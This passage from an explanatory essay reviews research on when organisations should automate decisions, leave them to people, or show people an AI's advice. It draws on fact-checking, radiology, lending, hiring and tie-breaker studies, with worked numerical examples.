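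Noti and colleagues prove that the algorithm cannot do better than choosing one set of cues and recommending it every time. Starting with familiar cues and moving on to harder ones has no advantage, because it delays the benefits of learning as well as the mistakes. The best set becomes more informative if the designer cares more about future cases or the person learns faster. In an emergency, when the current patient matters most, the algorithm should favour tests that the doctor already understands.

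The model leaves out cue competition because the doctor learns about each test separately. It also assumes that she gets closer to a test's true weight every time she uses it. If she seldom finds out which patients were ill, she may go on overreacting to test 1, and recommending it would keep making her diagnoses worse. Even if she does learn, her first patients get worse diagnoses and only later ones benefit. A hospital could avoid this by having her practise on past cases with known diagnoses before she uses the test on new patients.

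## Which cases to give to the person, the AI or both

An organisation with an AI system can let the AI decide a case, leave the case to a person working alone, or show the person the AI's prediction. An ideal reasoner should always see the prediction, because with it she would do at least as well, on average, as she or the AI would alone. The only reason to automate any of her cases would be to save her time.

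People combine evidence imperfectly, so showing them an AI's prediction can be worse than withholding it or letting the AI decide alone. In the radiology experiment, few cases were best read by a radiologist who could see the AI's prediction.

### Comparing assisted people with the AI alone

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, offer a way to choose between the three options without first working out which mistakes people make. Suppose an AI estimates the probability that a statement is true, and call its estimate x. The estimate must be calibrated, which means that 70% of the statements it puts at 70% really are true. An organisation with records of past estimates and outcomes can adjust the AI's raw figures to achieve this. Someone who simply follows the AI will answer "true" when x is above 50% and "false" when it is below, and will be right with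 probability

max(x, 1 − x)

Let V(x) be the probability that a person gets a case right after seeing the estimate x. The organisation should automate the case if V(x) is lower than max(x, 1 − x) and have a person decide it if V(x) is higher.

For example, suppose the AI gives each of 1,000 statements a 95% chance of being true, and people who see that figure judge 88% of the statements correctly. They make 120 mistakes, whereas always following the AI would produce 50. They might have overridden the AI 100 times, correcting 15 of its mistakes and adding 85 of their own. The 15 correct overrides may reflect information that the people had and the AI didn't, but unless the organisation can tell them from the other 85, it should automate all 1,000 cases.

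The method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, not on how the organisation chose which cases to show them. This assumption can fail when the person and the AI rely on the same evidence. Suppose their evidence is identical. If the AI's own estimate for each case is 50%, the person will also be unsure and will be right half the time. But if the "50%" shown is an average over cases the AI is certain about, some true and some false, the person will also be certain and will always be right.

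### A fact-checking experiment

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky tested the method on people who judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. The AI was GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, and it had no internet access. Participants could search the web, earned 35 cents for each correct answer and saw the right answer after every statement.

In the first stage (July 2024), 1,501 people each judged 30 statements with the AI's estimate on the screen. They were right 73.5% of the time, almost the same as the AI alone (73.3%), but they and the AI did well on different statements.

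| AI's estimate that the statement is true | Accuracy of following the AI | Accuracy of people who saw the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | 76% | 73% |
| 50% | 50% | 62% |
| 57% | 57% | 64% |
| 81% | 81% | 79% |

People contributed most when the AI was unsure. When its estimate was below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better by copying it.

The researchers used these results to predict the accuracy of five policies for dividing the work. In September 2024 they tried all five on 2,000 new participants, who each judged eight statements under each policy.

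| Policy | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides confident cases, people see its estimate for the rest | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest without its estimate | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| People decide everything and see the AI's estimate | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People decide everything and see one of three rough estimates | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People decide everything without the AI's estimates | 67.3% | 68.9% |

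Both policies that automated the cases where the AI was confident were more accurate than the AI alone, so people's judgement improved accuracy. Showing people the AI's estimates for the cases they decided made no clear difference (p = 0.44), because V(x) is nearly flat in the middle of the range. A person learns very little from seeing that the AI put a statement at 45% rather than 60%. The AI helped almost entirely by taking over the cases it was sure about. The policy that withheld the AI's estimates also automated slightly more cases, so it needed 16 seconds of human time per statement, averaged over all statements, compared with 20 seconds for the most accurate policy.

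The predictions were accurate to within 1.6 percentage points. The largest error was for people without the AI's estimates, who did better than predicted, probably because the statements that were easy for the AI were also easier for them.

Agarwal and colleagues also calculated that a formula combining each person's stated probability with the AI's estimate could be at most 75.3% accurate, barely above the best policy they tried. They conclude that having people report their judgements to the AI would gain little. However, the formula used only a single number from each person, so the result doesn't rule out a larger gain from passing on the underlying cues, such as a sentence someone found on a web page.

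### Effort and overconfidence

People made less effort when the AI was confident. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI's estimate was 100% than when it was 50%. Overall, seeing the AI's estimate reduced reported use of outside sources from 69% to 63% of statements, and the average time per statement from 48 to 45 seconds.

This effort crowd-out did little damage overall. The researchers estimated that it reduced how often people would have been right from their own evidence alone by only 0.1 percentage points. The loss was 2.7 points for statements that the AI rated below 25%, where people cut back their effort but still often overrode the AI.

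Participants' overconfidence in their own evidence reduced accuracy much more than the low weight they gave the AI. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true, and of those they called definitely true, 16% were false. In the updating equation from the radiology experiment, participants gave their own evidence a weight of 1.6 and the AI's a weight of 0.8, where 1 is correct for both. If the AI's estimate was 50%, someone whose own evidence justified an estimate of 80% would have given about 90%. Correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by an estimated 1.7 percentage points, while correcting the weight on the AI would have added only 0.1.

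These estimates depend on a statistical model of what participants knew, and the researchers had not preregistered this analysis. If the estimates are right, telling participants that the AI was more accurate than they thought would have achieved little, because their mistake was to overrate themselves. The radiologists made the opposite mistake, giving the AI too little weight rather than giving their own reading too much. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs may overrate themselves but be more open to advice.

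A designer might try to offset overconfidence by exaggerating the AI's estimates, for example by showing 100% whenever the actual estimate is at least 75%. If people believed the exaggerated figures, accuracy would rise to a predicted 74.7% without any automation. Once people learned what the figures meant, predicted accuracy would fall to 73.3%, slightly below the 73.5% predicted for unexaggerated estimates.

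### The same calculation with a 2026 model

V(x) describes people rather than a particular AI, so researchers can combine it with a new model's estimates to predict the best division of work without running another experiment. In the August 2026 version of their paper, Agarwal and colleagues did this for GPT-5.6 Sol, a mid-2026 frontier model, using 5,000 of the statements.

| | GPT-4o, no web search | GPT-5.6 Sol, with web search |
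|---|---|---|
| AI decides everything | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| People decide everything and see the AI's estimate | 74.1% | 83.0% |
| Best mix of automation and assisted people | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of statements that people decide in the best mix | 45.5% | 13.9% |

With Sol, the best mixed system would still leave roughly one statement in seven to people, but it would barely beat full automation because people were only slightly more accurate than Sol on most of those statements.

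Even this small benefit may be an overestimate. In 2024, people's web searches gave them evidence that GPT-4o lacked, because it could not search. Sol can read the same pages as the people, so their evidence probably overlaps more. Sol is also more accurate than the table suggests. The researchers checked 20 of its apparent errors, and in 12 the database's answer was wrong or ambiguous. If that share holds for all its apparent errors, Sol's real error rate is about 5% rather than 14%.

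The result applies to a task in which the AI can look up everything a person can. When a caller describes an injured child to a screener and the AI receives only past records, V(x) could stay above max(x, 1 − x) even for a very accurate AI. An agency would have to measure V(x) for its own staff, using the information they have.

### What reviews of many experiments found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the first large review of the question, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The AI systems it covered are now old. On average, people with AI performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two working alone. The average experiment therefore did not achieve *complementarity*, in which a person and an AI together do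 better than either does alone.

The outcome depended on who was better to begin with. When people were more accurate than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI was more accurate, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. One set of experiments used the same design and an equally accurate AI for different tasks:

| | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
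| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. A simpler explanation for part of the pattern could be that people always give some weight to their own answer, which hurts their performance more when that answer is much worse than the AI's.

The same three researchers have since built a review that updates itself, using AI agents to find papers and extract their results. The October 2026 edition (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, in *AutoAnalysis*) covers 420 papers on generative AI and finds a similar pattern. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 but fell short of whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.35, or by 0.20 without the outlying experiments. The second comparison rests on only 171 of the 1,955 results, because most studies never tested the AI alone. Medical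 studies also show this pattern. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a trial with 70 clinicians, those who worked with an AI made 82% to 85% of diagnoses correctly, compared with 75% for those with traditional resources and 90% for the AI alone. The gap between the assisted clinicians and the AI was not statistically significant.

People may still have something to add despite these averages, because the reviews mostly measure the effect of one policy, assisting people with everything. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 review, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, and only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to people and AI in advance. In the fact-checking experiment, assisting people with every statement was less accurate than using the AI alone, but dividing the statements between people and the AI was more accurate than either. *AutoAnalysis*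 also found better results where people and AI divided the work, though Vaccaro and colleagues warn that such studies may also differ from the others in other ways.

Another objection is that participants had little chance to learn when to trust the AI. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 review and found that participants were told the right answers as they went along in only ten. With such feedback, person-AI combinations beat the better of the two working alone by 0.12, and without it they fell short by 0.17. The difference is only suggestive, and none of the studies varied feedback at random. The fact-checking participants got feedback after every statement and remained overconfident, so feedback alone is not enough, at least over a few dozen cases.

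### Learning to defer

Computer scientists have developed a way to train an AI to divide the cases itself. In *learning to defer*, which *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) traces to work by Madras and colleagues, a system either makes a prediction or passes the case to a human expert. It learns from past cases for which it has both the right answer and the expert's decision, and it aims to pass on a case when

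expected cost of the expert's errors + cost of the expert's time < expected cost of the AI's errors

If doctors are no better than chance on some of the cases where the AI is unsure, the system can learn to keep those cases instead of passing all the uncertain ones to doctors.

*Human-Algorithm Collaboration* (Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi, 2022) gives an example of what such sorting can achieve. The table shows average losses for two equal-sized groups of patients, where lower is better.

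| | Doctor alone | Algorithm alone | Doctor using the algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 1.15 | 0.20 | 0.44 |
| Group 2 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.46 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

On average, the doctor using the algorithm does better than the doctor or the algorithm alone, but the second group does better with the doctor alone. If the hospital could tell the groups apart, it could send the first to the algorithm and the second to the doctor. The average loss would then fall to 0.275, and neither group would do worse than with the doctor alone.

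Experts may behave differently once the system is running. Suppose the AI in the fact-checking task decided only the statements it rated more than 58% likely to be true, and left the others to people without showing its estimates. One would predict 61.2% accuracy from how unaided people had done on such statements. Agarwal and colleagues' method predicts 65.3%, because people would know that fewer of the remaining statements were true and would adjust. Experts also have limited time, so *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) makes the penalty for passing on a case depend on how busy they are.

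For cue use, the main weakness of learning to defer is that it chooses between two answers instead of combining the evidence behind them. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) gives an example that can be put in medical terms. An AI uses a patient's vital signs, which narrow four possible diagnoses to two. Only a doctor can take the patient's oral history, which also narrows the four to two, and only one diagnosis fits both the vital signs and the history. If the AI and the doctor each use only their own evidence, each is right half the time, and no way of dividing the patients between them can do better. If the doctor instead enters the history into the AI, every diagnosis is correct.

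A hospital may therefore need to ask a doctor for a fact rather than a decision. This is practical when staff can name the cue in advance, as with an oral history, and harder when the cue is an impression they can't easily describe. AI assistance is still worthwhile where people and AI can improve on each other's answers in the same case. In *Roles of Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Humans*, an image-classification study, Fügener, Walzner and Gupta (2025) found that the best arrangement automated relatively easy images, gave people AI help where the two were about equally good, and left relatively difficult images to people alone.

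### Reasons to keep people when accuracy does not require it

Counting correct answers can favour automation simply because it treats all errors as equally bad. Suppose an AI gives each of 1,000 patients a 5% chance of having a disease. Automatically clearing them all would be right 95% of the time but would miss 50 ill patients. Doctors who see the AI's estimate miss only 25 but wrongly flag 95 healthy patients, so they are right 88% of the time. These accuracy figures match those in the earlier example, where the organisation should automate. But if missing the disease is ten times as bad as a false alarm, and each false alarm counts as one unit of harm, automation causes 500 units and the doctors cause 345, so the doctors should decide.

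An organisation can fix this by basing V(x) on how bad the consequences of errors are instead of on the number of correct answers, as long as it can say how bad they are. That is harder when people pursue aims that the AI's prediction leaves out, as child-protection workers do. If nobody can specify such an aim well enough to give it to the AI, there is good reason to leave the decision with a person, even one who predicts less accurately.

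Accountability is a different kind of reason to give a case to a person. People may want a judge to decide whether they go to prison because they can question her reasoning and appeal. Donahue and colleagues acknowledge that how someone reaches a prediction may matter more than the prediction itself. But *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) mentions the risk that sharing a decision can blur responsibility. If a judge approves whatever the AI recommends, she is accountable only formally, because she hasn't used her own judgment.

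By the estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, requiring a person to decide every case would lead to about 37 more mistakes in every 1,000 statements than the best mixed system. Those extra mistakes may be worth accepting in a criminal court but not in an office that sorts routine claims. Such an office could instead make a named official answerable for the automation rule and let anyone affected appeal to a person.

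People may be a weaker safeguard than expected when the AI meets unfamiliar cases. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes a 2021 study by Liu and colleagues in which people working with an AI did no better than the AI alone on three difficult tasks, using cases unlike those in its training data. By contrast, the child-protection workers in Allegheny County overrode most of the wrong scores, and they had other evidence that the software fault had not affected. A person seems more likely to catch a failure if she has evidence that doesn't depend on the AI.

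Automation can also hide such failures. An estimate of 95% is a good reason to automate only while 95% of such cases turn out as predicted. If an organisation gets feedback only on the cases the AI passes to people, it won't notice when this stops being true. It can guard against this by sending a random sample of the AI's confident cases to people who decide without seeing its prediction, and by checking how those cases turn out.

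## How and when to show the person the AI's advice

When a person and an AI can both contribute to a decision about a case, the organisation has to choose how to combine their contributions. Most systems show the person the AI's prediction and let her decide how to use it. She may then examine less of the evidence, count shared evidence twice or disregard a fact that only she knew. Researchers have tested several designs meant to prevent these mistakes, but they usually take more of people's time or show them less information.

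### Separate judgements and a tie-breaker

If someone makes a judgement before seeing the AI's advice and never revises it, the advice can't distort that judgement. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) tested a procedure built on this idea, called the *hybrid confirmation tree*. A person and an AI each decide a case without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, the decision stands; otherwise, a second person breaks the tie.

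Suppose people are right 70% of the time, the AI is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. The procedure can reach the right answer in three ways.

| What happens | Probability |
|---|---|
| First person and AI both right | 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 |
| First person right, AI wrong, second person right | 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.098 |
| First person wrong, AI right, second person right | 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.168 |

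The total is 82.6%, which is better than the person or the AI alone. It takes a second person in 38% of cases.

Now suppose that one person decides alone, sees the AI's answer and may change her mind. She accepts 60% of the corrections that would help her and 40% of those that would harm her. She is then right

0.56 + (0.7 × 0.2 × 0.6) + (0.3 × 0.8 × 0.6) = 78.8%

of the time, slightly less often than the AI. To match the tie-breaker, she would have to accept about 76% of the helpful corrections and still only 40% of the harmful ones.

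A tie-breaker improves on the AI only if she is right more often than the AI when the AI and the first person disagree. In this example, the AI is right in 63% of the disagreements and the tie-breaker in 70%. If the AI's overall accuracy were above about 84.5%, adding the tie-breaker would make decisions less accurate than following the AI alone.

Berger and colleagues tried the procedure on ten existing datasets with 41,809 decisions by 1,229 people, including dermatologists judging skin lesions and online workers predicting rearrests. They combined the AI's answers with those of people who had worked without it, and compared the results with the decisions of people who had seen the AI's advice. The tie-breaker procedure was more accurate than the people who had seen the advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points and by 4.45 points overall. It needed a second person in 22%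 to 49% of cases.

The advantage came from cases where the first person and the AI disagreed. The table shows how often each method reached the right answer in those cases.

| | AI right (21% of all cases) | AI wrong (13% of all cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Person who sees the AI's advice | 34% | 80% |
| Tie-breaker | 71% | 47% |

People who saw the advice mostly kept their first answer, whether or not it was right. By these figures, tie-breakers, who had no earlier answer to defend, gained about eight correct decisions in every 100 cases and lost about four.

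The 47% is a concern for anyone who wants to preserve private information, because the tie-breaker sided with the AI more than half the time when the first person was right and the AI was wrong. Suppose a doctor examines a patient and notices something that is not in the file. If a second doctor breaks the tie after reading only the file, she may side with the AI and overrule the first doctor. The study did not test this situation, because everyone in Berger and colleagues' datasets judged the same material. A hospital that used the procedure would have to give the second doctor the first doctor's observations without revealing the first doctor's conclusion.

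The study recombined old decisions rather than running a live trial. A real tie-breaker would know that a colleague and the AI had disagreed, which might change how she judged the case. The tie-breaker procedure also used more human time than the alternative it was compared with.

The procedure works better when the second person is good at the task. People who were weak at the task gained 17 points more from a strong tie-breaker than from AI advice, but with a weak tie-breaker, people generally did slightly worse than with advice. Berger and colleagues therefore suggest using senior staff to break ties. The procedure also beat advice with explanations in 11 of 16 comparisons. It did worse in three, all in a task where people had to spot fake hotel reviews. A human tie-breaker helped little there because people were right only 51% of the time, barely better than guessing, while the AI was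 right 87% of the time.

### When two people make the same mistakes

The 82.6% depends on errors being independent. Suppose that half of the time the second person reaches the same answer as the first, because both learned the same habits, and the other half she judges independently. She is right in 85% of the disagreements where the first person was right, but in only 35% of those where the first person was wrong. Accuracy falls to 76.3%, which is lower than that of the AI alone or the person who saw its advice.

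*The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) examines such correlations more generally. If people's answers are highly correlated with each other's and with the AI's, the procedure cannot be more accurate than both the AI and a majority vote of three people. It works best when the AI is about as accurate as people and makes different mistakes. In six datasets, it was up to ten percentage points more accurate than the majority vote and used 28% to 44% fewer human judgements. An organisation that already pays for several opinions on each case could therefore save time by replacing one of them with an AI's.

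### Asking only for what the AI lacks

A tie-breaker receives the first person's verdict but not her reasons. By contrast, a shop manager who knows about a street festival could report only how much the algorithm should change its forecast because of the festival. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms*, by Ibrahim, Kim and Tong, calls this a *private information adjustment* and compares it with asking for a complete forecast that the algorithm uses as an input.

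The two questions work equally well if the manager is perfectly consistent. If she always overestimates the effect of the season by 20 bottles, the company can learn to subtract both those 20 bottles and the algorithm's figure from her forecast, which leaves the festival's effect.

Random mistakes make this impossible. Suppose the algorithm handles price and season correctly, and the manager's errors about them vary from week to week with a standard deviation of 20 bottles. The effects of local events also have a standard deviation of 20. When her forecast is 40 above the algorithm's, the company can't tell how much of the difference comes from the event and how much from her mistake, so its best guess is 20 bottles for each. The average squared error of its guesses about the event's effect is 200. If she reports that effect directly and correctly, the error is zero.

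The adjustment's advantage shrinks if she is also bad at judging events. If her estimate of the event's effect has a further random error of 20 bottles, the average squared error is 267 for the full forecast and 200 for the adjustment. Ibrahim, Kim and Tong prove that, in general, the adjustment helps more when people are inconsistent about information the algorithm already has, and less when they are inconsistent about their private information. Their experiments with students and online workers supported this.

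The question is quick to ask, but people can answer it only if they know which features the algorithm uses and can separate their private information from everything else. This separation is harder when the private information is a general impression than when it is a specific event, such as a festival.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

If the person must make the final decision, the designer can at least delay the AI's answer until she has given her own. This delay is a *cognitive forcing function*, a step that interrupts quick acceptance and makes people reason. It is meant for people who stop thinking once they have an answer. Medicine and aviation used such steps long before current AI, for example by requiring a doctor to name an alternative before accepting a diagnosis.

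The evidence for forcing functions is mixed. According to the summary in *AI Watchdog* (2026), they have reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations in one-off decisions. But three versions failed to reduce bias in an experiment with 373 people on psychiatric violence risk, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that people often found the most effective versions frustrating or cumbersome.

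People who decide first can still give up a good answer after they see the AI's advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts judged each case alone before they saw the AI's assessment, then moved about halfway towards it (a mean weight of advice of 0.51). They moved towards it whether or not this would improve their answer, and seemed to move further under time pressure. People in the hiring experiment with displayed reasoning also committed to an answer first, and still lost some of the benefit of their private cue.

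A longer delay may work better. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) tested AI help for people who mark arousals, or brief awakenings, in sleep recordings. Some had the AI from the start, and others used it as a final quality check. Those who used it as a final check improved on the AI's own arousal counts by about four times as much as those who had it from the start, and they missed fewer arousals overall. Timing alone did not significantly affect how accurately people marked individual arousals. Many participants still preferred to have the AI from the start because it made the work faster and gave them more confidence.

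People may also be unwilling to reconsider when advice comes late, as in Douglas County, where the risk score changed hardly any of the child-protection teams' decisions. So delaying the advice helps people keep relying on the cues they have already used, but it may also reduce how much the AI helps them.

### Showing advice only when it is likely to help

People who see advice on every case have to work out for themselves when to follow it. Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, used a separate model to decide when to show advice. In their experiment, 1,096 online participants each estimated the risk that 50 defendants would break the terms of their release before trial. After each estimate, the model compared it with a risk algorithm's figure and the defendant's details, and showed the algorithm's figure only if it was likely to be more accurate than the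 participant's. They had trained the model on 6,250 estimates from an earlier experiment.

The table shows the average score (1 minus the squared error) and how often people adopted the algorithm's exact figure when it differed from their own.

| When people saw the algorithm's figure | Score | Adopted it |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.719 | – |
| On a random selection of cases | 0.755 | 68% |
| Always, after a first estimate | 0.770 | 31% |
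| When the model expected it to help | 0.781 | 74% |
| When it really was more accurate | 0.825 | 72% |

The trained model improved slightly on constant advice but did not make people better than the algorithm alone, which scored about 0.80. On a second measure, based on the plain error, people with the model beat the algorithm (0.622 compared with about 0.60). But extreme answers can score better on that measure, because someone who thinks the risk is 10% can expect a higher score by saying zero. The last row is an upper limit that no real system can reach, because it uses the outcomes to decide when to give advice.

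People paid more attention to advice they saw less often. Even among people who got advice on randomly chosen cases, those who happened to see it less often followed it more closely. Noti and Chen call this a scarcity effect and suggest that people get used to constant advice and start to ignore it.

Selective advice also preserved people's tendency to predict zero risk in some cases, which the algorithm never did. Participants who never saw the algorithm's figures predicted zero in 10.5% of cases, and these estimates were more accurate than their others. With selective advice, participants still predicted zero in 11.0% of cases. Participants who always saw the figures almost stopped predicting zero, even in the estimates they made before the figure appeared. Asking for a first answer therefore does not guarantee an independent one if people have already seen the AI's answers to many similar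 cases.

Selective advice also has less obvious drawbacks. If a court treated every defendant with an estimated risk above 30% as high-risk, people with selective advice would have missed 51% of the defendants who broke their terms, compared with 42% for people with constant advice. But they would have wrongly flagged fewer of the defendants who kept to their terms (23% compared with 38%), so whether selective advice is an improvement depends on how bad each mistake is. The model also needs past cases with known outcomes and unaided human estimates. It compares two estimates but not the reasons behind them, so it might display advice that contradicts a person whose unusual answer is based on a fact the model can't use.

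### Recommendations that allow for overrides

An AI could also leave the easy cases to people and fit its recommendations to the rest. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, tested this in a hiring game with 1,083 people. Each participant decided whether to hire each of 25 applicants. Participants knew the applicant's role, while the algorithm had data only on personality type, from A to E. A chart showed everyone how role and personality type together determined who was good. All the engineers were good, as were 60% of the sales applicants and 40% of the communications applicants.

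Type E shows how the design works. Three of the five type-E applicants were good, so an algorithm built to maximize accuracy recommends "hire". But two of those three were engineers, whom a sensible participant would hire anyway. Only one of the remaining three applicants was good, so "don't hire" is the more useful recommendation. An algorithm that gives it is less accurate on its own (72% compared with 76%), but people can correct it where it is wrong.

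| Recommendations | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| None | 69.5% |
| Most accurate algorithm | 76.2% |
| Silent where people should do better | 78.8% |
| Fitted to the non-engineers | 81.6% |
| Fitted to the non-engineers, and sometimes silent | 80.1% |

The version in the last row would have been best for an ideal participant. McLaughlin and Spiess think real participants may have found it too complicated, although its result is statistically indistinguishable from the result in the row above.

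This is a direct way to protect private information, since the designer assumes people will use that information and builds the advice around it. But a manager who doesn't understand the design may obey "don't hire" and reject a good engineer. Of the 961 participants who got recommendations, 376 failed at least one question about how their algorithm worked, and the differences between the algorithms were mostly insignificant for this group.

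The designer must also know what people know and when they will override the AI. McLaughlin and Spiess therefore derive a cautious rule that needs only past unaided decisions and their outcomes. When both kinds of error are equally bad, the rule recommends hiring a type of applicant if most of the rejected applicants of that type were good, and recommends against hiring if most of the hired ones were bad. Otherwise it gives no advice. The rule is safe as long as people are no more likely to follow advice when their own decision was right than when it was wrong, and decide at least as well as before when they get no advice or ignore it.

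Caution has a drawback here too. Unaided participants rejected some type-E applicants, and 53% of those were good, so the rule would recommend hiring type E, the opposite of the most useful advice. The rule cannot take into account that people would have hired the engineers whatever it recommended. Using it also requires knowing how good the rejected applicants were, which employers rarely find out.

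### A yes or no instead of a percentage

Some designs withhold detail from people who would misuse it. Suppose a loan officer estimates a 30% chance of repayment and the AI estimates 60%. The AI's estimate already takes into account everything she has seen, so she should adopt it and approve the loan. If she averages the two, she gets 45% and turns the applicant down. Now suppose her screen shows only "Yes, above 50%", and applicants with this message have an average repayment chance of 80%. If she averages 30% and 80%, she gets 55% and approves the loan.

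In *Calibrated Coarsening*, Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) tested such messages on 149 loan specialists with an average of 12 years' experience. Each specialist judged 50 real applications with known outcomes, ten under each of five conditions.

| What the specialist saw | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Application only | 67.8% |
| AI's probability of repayment | 69.8% |
| Whether it was above 30% | 68.8% |
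| Whether it was above 50% | 73.8% |
| Whether it was above 70% | 66.6% |

Only the 50% threshold helped. In this task, someone who knew only the AI's figure should switch from refusing to approving at 50%, because both kinds of mistake are equally bad. Specialists also decided about 7% faster with the 50% threshold message than with the probability. The order in which they saw the AI's message and the application made no systematic difference, though they saw the message first in only about 10% of decisions.

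The AI alone would have been right 82% of the time, because the specialists had no information that it lacked. The case for automation is strongest in this situation, so the yes-or-no message is mainly useful where the law or company rules require a person to decide.

Showing only a "Yes" or "No" could do harm when people know something the AI doesn't. Suppose a loan officer learns something that should divide an applicant's odds of repayment by three. If the AI had put the chance of repayment at 95%, it falls to 86%, and the applicant is still a good risk. If the AI had put it at 55%, it falls to 29%, and the applicant is now a bad risk. The officer sees "Yes" in both cases, so she can't tell which applicant to refuse.

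In the fact-checking experiment, rough estimates did no better than exact ones. Dreyfuss and Hoong point out that their participants were professionals and that their theory, unlike the fact-checking study's, allows for overlap between the person's evidence and the AI's. Either difference could explain the conflicting results, and no experiment has yet separated their effects.

### Second opinions and rival AIs

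A person who doubts an AI's advice can seek a second opinion. Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, had online workers decide whether film reviews were positive or negative with help from an AI that was right about 15 of the 20 reviews. In the first experiment (428 people), some also saw another worker's answer. Those who did followed the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. Their accuracy did not change significantly, and they took longer. A second experiment (516 people) gave similar results, even when the second opinion supposedly came from another AI.

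This is partly because the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, so a second opinion that disagreed with it at random would contradict three correct answers for every wrong one. Lu and colleagues therefore let 336 people ask for a second opinion when they wanted one. Those who asked at least once followed fewer of the AI's wrong answers without rejecting more of its right ones, but only if the second opinions usually agreed with the AI. This result is weaker than the others because people chose whether to ask.

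An organisation may be unable to control whether its staff consult a second AI. In Liu and Sinchaisri's forecasting game, people who saw forecasts from both a municipal AI and a personal assistant gave the municipal AI's a weight of 0.37 and the personal assistant's a weight of 0.28. The researchers worked out how an AI adviser could adjust its own forecast if it can predict the other AI's. If the right answer is 100 and the personal assistant forecasts 120, the municipal AI can forecast 80, so that the two average 100.

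In the experiment this reduced the average error from 30.3 to 24.9, but the difference could easily be due to chance. People also gave some weight to their own first forecast, so the two errors did not fully cancel out. Even if the method worked reliably, it would be hard to justify. The experimenters could calculate the opposing forecast only because they knew the right answer, and an adviser who knew the right answer could just give it. Anyone who did not open the personal assistant would get a deliberately wrong forecast.

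### A lender's choice

Suppose a bank gets 1,000 loan applications. In 800 of them, everything relevant is in the file. In the other 200, an interview reveals a fact that the AI lacks, such as a new job that starts next month. Loan officers working alone correctly decide 70% of the 800 and 90% of the 200. The AI correctly decides 85% of the 800 and 60% of the 200. Each interview costs $10 of an officer's time, and so does reading each file.

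The table compares five designs, assuming that officers who see the AI's answer accept 60% of helpful corrections and 40% of harmful ones, as before, and that errors are independent within each group of applications. A tie-breaker reads the file but does not repeat the interview. If she doesn't learn what the interview revealed, she is right about half of the 200.

| Design | Wrong decisions | Cost of officers' time |
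|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 200 | $0 |
| Officer decides and sees the AI's answer | 193 | $20,000 |
| Tie-breaker who doesn't know the new fact | 172 | $23,720 |
| Tie-breaker who knows the new fact | 139 | $23,720 |
| Officer reports only the new fact, and the bank adjusts the AI's estimate | 140 | $10,000 |

If the bank can use the reported facts well enough to get 90% of the 200 right, the last design prevents 60 mistakes for $10,000. That is worthwhile if the average mistake costs more than about $167. The informed tie-breaker prevents only one more mistake for another $13,720.

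The answer changes if officers can't put what they learn into words, because the bank then can't ask for an adjustment and a tie-breaker won't know what the first officer noticed. Compared with the AI alone, the uninformed tie-breaker prevents about 28 mistakes at a cost of roughly $860 each. That might be worth paying for mortgages but not for small loans.

Overlap between the officers matters as much as overlap with the AI. If half of the time the second officer reaches the same answer as the first for reasons unrelated to the truth, even the informed tie-breaker procedure makes 199 mistakes. The bank would be paying $23,720 to do about as well as the AI alone. The bank can check for this overlap by having pairs of officers separately judge the same past applications and seeing how often they make the same mistake. Because of the selective labels problem, these applications would ideally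 include some that the bank approved at random.

If the bank later gives the AI recordings of the interviews, the officers may have no private information left. The bank should stop asking for adjustments once they no longer improve the AI's predictions. If regulators still require an officer to make the final decision, it would then be better to show the officer a yes or no based on the bank's approval threshold than the exact probability.
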